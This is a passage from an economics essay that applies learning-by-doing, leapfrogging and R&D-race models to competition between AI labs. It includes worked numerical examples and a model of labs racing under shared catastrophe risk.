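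This advantage has a limit. If one country makes all the shoes, the other's experience approaches a fraction φ of the maker's, and the ratio of their productivities approaches (1/φ)^ε. Specialisation locks in only if the difference in wages is smaller than that ratio. If φ is 1, experience doesn't change relative productivity.

Lock-in means that a temporary shock can have permanent effects. An oil boom or a period of tight monetary policy can keep a country's currency high long enough to drive some of its industries abroad. Those industries stay abroad after the currency falls, because foreign producers now have more experience. A government can also use lock-in deliberately, by protecting one industry at a time until that industry has enough experience to compete.

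### How much spillover removes the protection?

We can apply Krugman's equations to two labs that compete for the same work, using illustrative numbers that do not come from a published model. The leader starts with 100 units of its own output and the follower with 60, and ε is 0.32. The leader is cheaper, so it gets all further orders. The table shows the leader's productivity divided by the follower's.

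| Spillover share φ | At the start | When the leader has made 1,000 units | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 2.47 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.81 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Now suppose the follower finds cheaper electricity and chips, so that its inputs cost 20% less than the leader's. It can undercut the leader as long as the ratio is below 1.25. This is true in every row at the start, but only where φ is 0.5 or 0.9 once the leader has made 1,000 units. With these numbers, experience protects the leader from this rival only if the spillover share is below one half and the leader has produced enough.

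A follower without cheaper inputs would need a subsidy to win orders, though a smaller one when spillovers (φ) are stronger. When the leader has made 1,000 units, the subsidy would initially have to cover 45% of the follower's costs if φ is 0.1, 18% if φ is 0.5, and 3% if φ is 0.9. In all three cases, the follower has to make another 940 units before it can compete unaided, because the two labs have equal experience only when they have made the same number of units.

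Nobody has published an estimate of φ for AI labs, but researchers have measured it in other industries. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that memory chip makers learned about three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of a rival's, which puts φ at about a third. They also found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience, the same rate as in this example. With these values, an established chip maker's advantage from experience could never exceed 42%.

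### When each product has only so much to teach

Under a power law, every doubling of experience brings the same percentage gain, without limit. *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (Young 1991) assumes instead that learning in each good stops once the good's cost reaches a floor. Some industry studies found that learning curves do flatten out, but Young calls most of the empirical work "remarkably sloppy" because it rarely separates the effects of experience from those of investment, research and design changes.

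In Young's model, countries can move on to an endless series of more sophisticated goods. What a country learns from making one good also helps it make others it has not yet mastered, but no knowledge passes between countries. If countries made only one good, the follower would eventually reach the same floor and the leader's advantage would disappear.

In this model, a country's technology improves in proportion to the number of workers making goods they are still learning to make. Without trade, half of the workers make such goods. With trade, the leader's simplest goods compete with the follower's most advanced ones. Lower wages let the follower undercut the leader on simple goods, so the leader moves workers into advanced goods, where it is still learning. The leader's better technology lets it outcompete the follower in advanced goods, which pushes the follower's workers back into goods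 they have already mastered. As a result, more than half of the leader's workers are learning, compared with less than half of the follower's.

If the countries have equal populations, even a tiny initial advantage grows without limit. The follower can catch up only if it starts close behind and has a much larger population. Young's equations imply that it needs more than three times as many workers as the leader even when the two are almost level, and still more if the gap is wider. A follower that never catches up may still gain from trade, because it can buy the leader's ever cheaper and more advanced goods.

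The model takes the series of new goods as given. In *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (1991), Young makes learning depend on invention, so the gains from experience run out unless someone develops new technologies. Young cites a study of oil refining in which costs fell by 1.5% a year when firms first introduced new processes, and by 4.5% a year as they improved them. A lead in inventing methods can therefore be worth less than a lead in improving them.

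### Competing for the next customer

Countries in these trade models don't act strategically, because their many small firms sell at cost. A large firm may sell at a loss to gain experience or to keep a rival from gaining it.

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, study two such firms. Their products differ somewhat, and buyers arrive one after another with tastes that the firms can't fully predict. Each sale moves the seller one step down its learning curve until it reaches the bottom. Both firms set their prices with future sales in mind.

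Cabral and Riordan distinguish two kinds of dominance. Under "increasing dominance", the firm with more experience is more likely to win the next sale. Under "increasing increasing dominance", its chance of winning also rises as its lead grows. They prove that both hold if the weight firms give to future profits is either low enough or high enough.

If the firms care only about the present, the leader wins more often simply because its costs are lower. If they are very patient, the leader also has a strong reason to defend its lead. If the follower catches up, both firms have to cut prices, and the leader loses more than the follower gains.

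Between these extremes, the follower may want the sale more than the leader does, because a leader at the bottom of its learning curve learns nothing from another sale, while the follower's costs still fall with each one. Cabral and Riordan find examples in which neither kind of dominance holds when learning ends after only two sales. A learning curve alone therefore does not ensure that the leader will extend its lead.

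When the stronger kind of dominance holds, the firms would make more profit if neither could learn, because they give away the gains from learning in low prices. Society as a whole still benefits from the learning. Because the learning curve has a bottom, a follower that keeps making some sales will eventually reach it too, so the leader's cost advantage becomes permanent only if the follower leaves the market. This can happen if firms have fixed costs that they can avoid by closing down, because the leader can then profit from pricing low enough to drive the follower out.

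*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) adds the possibility that firms lose know-how, for instance when experienced staff leave. In the model, forgetting can hurt the follower, even though a firm with more know-how is more likely to lose some in any period. Firms that never forget all reach the bottom of the learning curve eventually, but a follower that forgets has to keep winning sales just to maintain its know-how. The leader can cut its prices whenever the follower gets close, and the follower may give up.

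Forgetting can therefore turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, but not always. For some rates of learning and forgetting, the model has several equilibria. Depending on how aggressively each firm expects the other to compete, the two may share the market fairly evenly or one may dominate. If firms forget so fast that neither can build up know-how, the leader has no advantage to protect.

### What counts as experience at an AI lab

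None of these models is about AI labs. The closest published application is RAND's model of two blocs, which has a coefficient for how much wider use of the leader's AI improves the leader's technology. The applications to labs below are unpublished extensions.

Research runs, deployment and model generations could each count as output in these models. A lab that has run more experiments has a better idea of which ones to try next. Spillovers from this kind of experience are probably small, because labs seldom publish failed experiments. A lab also learns from deployment where its models go wrong in real use. Spillovers from deployment are probably larger, because a rival can study a released model and train on its outputs. A leader that does not release its best model prevents these spillovers but learns less from customers.

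When experience is measured in model generations, it gives the leader little protection. With an ε of 0.32, a lab that has built two generations is 25% more productive than one that has built one. If the leader stays one generation ahead, its advantage falls to 3% by the time it has built ten generations and the follower nine.

If each generation is like one of Young's goods, the leader always works on a generation it can still learn a lot from. Customers with difficult tasks go to the leader, and the follower sells cheaper models of a kind both labs already know how to make. Young's result would then apply if the labs learned mainly from what they sold. But a follower can train a frontier model even without customers for it, so competition for sales doesn't push it out of frontier research.

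The main difference between learning by doing and AI that does research is that a manufacturer's experience depends on its orders. If the number of orders is fixed, a more productive manufacturer fills them with fewer workers and gains no extra experience. A lab that has automated its research uses its own software, so all the extra research that better software does counts as experience, regardless of sales.

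If all of a lab's output is research and that output is proportional to S, the learning curve becomes the research equation with λ equal to 1 and r equal to ε. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, r is only 0.32, below the plausible range of about 0.4 to 2 for AI software. For r to exceed 1, each doubling would have to cut the cost per unit by more than half. With an ordinary learning curve, the gap between two equally equipped labs would therefore shrink, unless the leader got more of the work.

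Cabral and Riordan's model assumes fixed demand, so each sale the leader wins is one the follower loses. This assumption fits AI labs badly. When total work grows quickly, both labs can gain experience at once, and recent work soon outweighs any head start. If the leader starts with 100 units and the follower with 60, and each makes 200 more in the next year, the leader's advantage falls from 18% to 5% even without spillovers. A follower with too few chips to match the leader's output would benefit less from this growth.

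In these models, learning is also slow and stays within the organisation that did the work. A factory passes on its experience to one worker or machine at a time, whereas a lab can train a lesson into a model and every copy has it at once. Other labs can pick up the lesson just as quickly if they can train on the model's outputs, so these spillovers speed up with the leader's research instead of happening at a fixed monthly rate.

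AI models don't forget what they have learned unless someone retrains them, but experience with a method loses its value when a better method replaces it. If AI research makes methods obsolete faster, labs will have to keep running new experiments just to maintain their know-how. As in the model with forgetting, this could hurt the follower more than the leader, especially if the leader has enough chips to keep up with every new method and the follower does not.

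## Leapfrogging and research races: models in which the follower can overtake

In the two-lab baseline, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader at the same speed but later, so it never gets ahead. Learning from the leader doesn't change this, because once the labs are level there is nothing left to copy. To overtake, the follower has to get through some stage faster than the leader did or take a different route. This could happen because the follower has more chips or because the leader slows down, as in Gan's two-country model when the leader puts too little compute into capability research. Economists have studied two other ways the follower can overtake, in models where a new technology makes the leader's experience worthless and in models where firms choose how hard to work.

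### A technology that looks worse to the leader

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, try to explain why technological leadership passes from one country to another. In 1700, income per person was about 50% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain, but by 1820 Britain was ahead. They suggest that technology usually improves gradually through experience, which favours the leader, but that old experience is occasionally of little use for a new breakthrough. The leader then has good reason to ignore the breakthrough.

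Their model has two countries, Britain and the United States, which have equal workforces and can make food equally well. In manufacturing, a country's productivity rises with its own experience of the method it uses, but each further unit of experience adds less. Firms learn only from other firms in their own country. Britain starts with far more experience, so it makes all the manufactured goods, and demand for them keeps its wages high. If people spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods, British wages are 1.5 times American wages.

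Suppose a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old method and an American would make 4. With a new method, an inexperienced worker in either country makes 7. If the American wage is 1 a day, each unit costs:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (wage 1.5) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| United States (wage 1) | 0.25 | 0.14 |

British firms keep the old method, while American firms adopt the new one and undercut them. At these wages, this happens whenever the new method initially produces between 6.7 and 10 units a day. American firms then gain experience with the new method and still have much to learn from using it, while British firms have already learned most of what they can from the old one. If the new method ends up better, the United States overtakes Britain, and a later breakthrough could reverse their positions again. Brezis and Krugman (1993) apply the same idea to cities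 in *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities*.

Even far-sighted British firms would wait to switch, because all firms in the country share what any of them learns. A firm that switched early would bear the cost while its competitors got the same benefit. A well-informed government might therefore do well to pay firms to switch.

A large AI lab keeps much of what it learns, so its position is more like that government's. It can justify working on a method that is worse today if it expects the method to improve. This makes leapfrogging less likely between labs than between countries.

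### Could a new training method let a lab leapfrog?

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging. They did not write about AI, and the applications to labs here are unpublished extensions.

One condition is a large difference in wage costs between the leader and the challenger. Some trailing labs pay researchers less, but every lab needs expensive chips. A lab's closest equivalent to high wages is what its chips earn in their present use. If the leader's chips earn twice as much as the follower's, the leader gives up twice as much by moving them to an untried method. But the condition fails if the leader can rent more chips at the price the follower pays.

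The new method must also look unproductive at first to an experienced producer. This is plausible, because a lab would compare an early version of the new method with one it has spent years tuning. But some methods look better to the leader from the start. The transformer helps most at large scale, so a lab with few chips would have had less reason to adopt it. Reasoning models, another major change, came from OpenAI, which was not trying to catch up.

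Then the new method must eventually be much better than the old one. This is easiest when the old method is close to its limit. If r is above 1 and the limit is far away, the leader's existing method keeps improving faster and faster while a challenger tries to overtake it. Leapfrogging is therefore more likely after an acceleration has slowed than during one.

The hardest condition for followers to meet will be that experience with the old method must be of little use with the new one. Human researchers can apply their general skills to a new method. After full automation, the condition becomes even harder to meet, because AI researchers that a lab built with the old method can work on the new one immediately.

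In the running example, with λ at 1, the leader's software is 15 times as good as the follower's after 12 months, but the leader is only 56% faster because its problems are harder. If both labs then start on a new method from the same point, their problems are equally hard. The follower loses its only advantage, which was having easier problems, and the leader is 15 times as fast.

At that speed, a step that takes the follower 15 months takes the leader one month, so the follower would need a 14-month head start to finish at the same time. If λ is 0.3, the leader's software is only 3.6 times as good and the leader is about 1.5 times as fast on the new method, so the follower would need a shorter head start.

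One can reply that a lab's lead also depends on compute, data and code, which may not carry over to a new method. A cluster designed for one huge training run may be poorly suited to many small ones. Text collected for pretraining may be of little use to a method that learns by trial and error. The lab may have to rewrite years of code. The AI researchers may also be less helpful with an unfamiliar method, since the solutions in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests mostly combined known ones.

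These losses would remove some of the leader's advantages without putting it behind. Most AI chips can run many kinds of training, and AI systems are good at rewriting code. The follower would still have to start earlier or work faster to overtake. Its chances are better before full automation, when both labs depend on people of similar ability, or if it can rent a model almost as good as the leader's.

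The leader might start late because it can't tell which method will work best. *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change* (Schivardi and Schneider, 2008) models this uncertainty with an established firm and a startup that improve an old and a new technology at the same time while learning which has more potential. A lab with millions of AI researchers could likewise put some of them on every promising method, which would make it harder for a follower to surprise it.

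### Who gains more from the next invention?

In the models of the two labs so far, each lab does as much research as its resources allow. If firms instead choose how much to invest, their choice depends on how much more they earn if they succeed than if they don't.

Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year and its follower earns nothing. If the follower draws level, price competition leaves each firm with $20 million. The leader loses $80 million and the follower gains $20 million, so the leader is willing to spend more to keep the follower behind than the follower is to catch up. Economists call this the efficiency effect, and it arises whenever two firms earn more in total when one is ahead than when they are level.

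Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this reasoning in 1982 to argue that a monopolist would outspend its challengers to patent the next technology. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, described their thesis as saying that the monopolist could win even if it was worse at research. Salant objected that this holds only if firms cannot sell patents. If they can, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race, because it can then sell the patent to the monopolist.

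An opposite effect makes leaders less eager to innovate. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that the profits from a monopolist's new product partly replace profits it already earns. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year from its current product, and a new product would earn its inventor $120 million a year and make the current one worthless. An outsider would gain $120 million a year by inventing the new product, but the leader would gain only $20 million.

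Which effect is stronger depends partly on how certain the leader is that someone else will invent the product. If a challenger is sure to do so unless the leader gets there first, the leader will earn either $120 million or nothing, so the profits from its old product no longer discourage it from investing. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that this can change if the challenger may fail. The leader may then go on earning $100 million for years without inventing anything, so it may invest less than the challenger, even though it knows that its profits will eventually end.

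Reinganum's case seems closer to the position of AI labs because AI research is highly uncertain. Gilbert and Newbery's argument also depends on a prize that only the winner can have. Gilbert notes that a firm may be able to pre-empt competitors if a head start gives it a distinct advantage in securing an exclusive right. AI labs mostly protect their training methods by secrecy, which does not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently. Pre-emption makes more sense for a large contract or a chip factory's output.

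Neither theory includes the feedback from better AI to faster research. A manufacturer that already earns close to the maximum profit has little reason to improve its product, but an AI lab in the same position has more reason to keep investing because a better model also speeds up its research.

### When two firms race for years

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) study an ongoing contest between two firms, rather than a race for one patent that ends when someone wins it. The firms' efforts, together with luck, keep changing the gap between them. They find that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' joint payoff, which is their combined profits minus their effort costs.

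In the example above, the firms together earn $100 million when one is ahead and $40 million when they are level. Profits therefore tend to widen the gap, a pattern called increasing dominance. The cost of effort can strengthen or weaken this tendency, for instance because a firm can relax when the gap is very wide. Budd and colleagues also find, in simulations, that firms' efforts and changes in the gap can reinforce each other. In some of these equilibria, the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader.

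In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) assume that a follower must draw level before it can compete for the lead. In their version with very large innovations, firms invest most when they are level. With the profits in our example, a level firm gains $80 million by getting ahead. A follower gains only $20 million by drawing level, plus the chance to take the lead afterwards.

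A simpler version in *Competition and Innovation*, by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), gives exact formulas. Let P be the leader's profit as a share of the industry's revenue, and d the fraction of that profit that a level firm gains by getting ahead. A follower also catches up at a rate m just by copying. Ignoring interest, the effort of each level firm, x₀, and the effort of a follower, x₁, are:

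x₀ = √(m² + 2dP) − m

x₁ = √(m² + x₀² + 2P) − m − x₀

Effort means the expected number of innovations a year, and an effort of x costs x²/2 of the industry's revenue. Suppose that revenue is $200 million a year, P is 0.5, d is 0.8 and m is 0.1. Each level firm then chooses an effort of 0.8, and a follower chooses 0.38. A level firm spends $64 million a year on research while earning only $20 million, because it hopes to become the leader. The follower spends about $15 million. The table shows what happens if level rivals compete more or less fiercely.

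| Yearly profit of each level firm | Effort when level | Follower's effort | Average time level | Average time apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.61 | 0.46 | 10 months | 21 months |
| $20 million | 0.80 | 0.38 | 7.5 months | 25 months |
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.35 | 7 months | 27 months |

When competition is fiercer, firms that are level try harder to escape it and followers try less hard to catch up, so one firm is ahead more of the time. The lead still changes hands, because once the firms are level, each is equally likely to get ahead. In the middle row, this happens about once every five and a half years.

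Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. Companies in more competitive industries differed more in productivity, as the model predicts. Innovation, which they measured by patents and how often later patents cited them, was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

The leader does no research in this version only because the follower is assumed to learn the leader's previous technology automatically whenever the leader innovates. The leader can therefore never get more than one step ahead. The paper from 2000 also covers gaps of any size. If each innovation is very small, leaders invest about as much as firms that are level, and the follower's effort depends on how similar the firms' products are. If customers see real differences between the products, a follower does more research the further behind it is. If the products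 are identical, drawing level earns the follower nothing, so it does almost no research.

In this model, a follower works harder the further behind it is, because a single success takes it all the way to the frontier. Such a jump is more like stealing a rival's weights than doing ordinary research. If a lab had to cover the whole distance itself, a wider gap would more likely discourage it.

### Gan's racing labs

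In the paper on prizes and shared hazard, Gan studies how fast labs choose to go when speed brings both commercial rewards and a risk of catastrophe. The model has three identical labs at the start of the 18-month path used in Gan's other work. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, and that share determines when it reaches AI that surpasses human scientists. If a catastrophe occurs at any lab, all of them lose everything. Otherwise each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize worth three times that business.

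Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but does not guarantee a win. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive at the same time.

Each lab then compares the cost of a month's delay with the risk it avoids. Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks. The "hurdle" is how much a month's delay must reduce this total for a lab to accept it. With N labs, it is:

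hurdle = N × discount rate + (N − 1) × head-start effect × prize share

The discount rate is 0.25% a month, the head-start effect is 7.5% a month, and the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. The hurdle for three labs is therefore about 8.3% a month. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab considers only its own share of the harm its speed might do. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would lose ground to a rival, and the hurdle would be 0.25% a month.

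| | Compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because the 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan chose the head-start effect so that three racing labs would put half of their compute into research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%.

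If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, it has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize. With that lab practically out of the contest, the other two have less to gain from speed, so they cut their research share from 50% to 35% and finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

A smaller slowdown can have the opposite effect. Rivals slow down in response if the prize is large enough compared with a lab's ordinary business, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times that business, which is exactly the value Gan uses.

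The pace that labs choose also depends on leakage. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk from its own research. In the model, labs then slow to the pace of the common rule. This effect is absent from models with fixed effort, where leakage only helps the follower. In practice, labs would publish with a delay and keep some research private, so they would still race to some extent.

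Labs race harder when takeoff is faster. If the head-start effect stays the same, they put 95% of their compute into research when the full-speed path takes 9 or 12 months, but only 33% when it takes 36 months. On a faster path, each month at a dangerous level of capability carries more risk, so getting past that level quickly avoids more risk.

All labs in the model start from the same position, choose their pace once and do not react to each other's progress. The model therefore describes a race between close rivals better than one between an established leader and a follower. Gan cites a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms race when the risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities.

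### Coasting, giving up and gambling

In the two-lab model, the follower's relative pace, κ, depends on its chips. If labs choose their effort, κ also depends on the size of the gap and on what each lab stands to gain.

A leader that feels secure may slow its research. Suppose it moves half of its research compute to serving customers from the day it automates research. An equally equipped follower then has twice the leader's research compute, enough to close a three-month lead in about ten months. But the leader could see the follower catching up and move the compute back to research, so slowing down is more likely to narrow the lead than to let the follower pass, unless the leader misjudges how close the follower is.

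If customers buy only the best model, a follower may give up trying to catch up and could spend its compute on serving cheap models instead of on research. The lead would then grow faster than the labs' chip stocks imply. A follower could also decide to stay a few months behind, because copying costs less than leading. A steady lag may reflect a business decision as much as a lack of chips or knowledge.

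The follower may also gamble. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, studies two rivals that spend the same fixed amount on research and choose only which of two methods to try. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same method, and independently if they choose different ones.

Suppose the better method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. If both firms use the better one, they succeed or fail together, so the gap never changes. If the follower switches to the other, it closes the gap by a step 22.5% of the time and falls another step behind 27.5% of the time. It loses ground on average but has some chance of catching up. A leader that is far ahead prefers to copy the follower's choice, as the leading boat in a two-boat sailing race copies its rival's moves.

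Cabral proves that when the two methods are almost equally good and the leader is far enough ahead, both firms choose between them at random. The leader picks the better method more often than the follower does, so the gap grows on average even though both spend the same. If one method is much better, both firms use it.

For an AI lab, an unproven training method would be this kind of gamble. Cabral's model fixes budgets, so the leader cannot try the follower's method as well as its own. A leader with a large automated workforce could try both if it knew what the follower was doing. Cabral suspects that a leader who could see the follower's choice before making its own would pull ahead faster. A follower that gambles therefore has a strong reason to keep its method secret.
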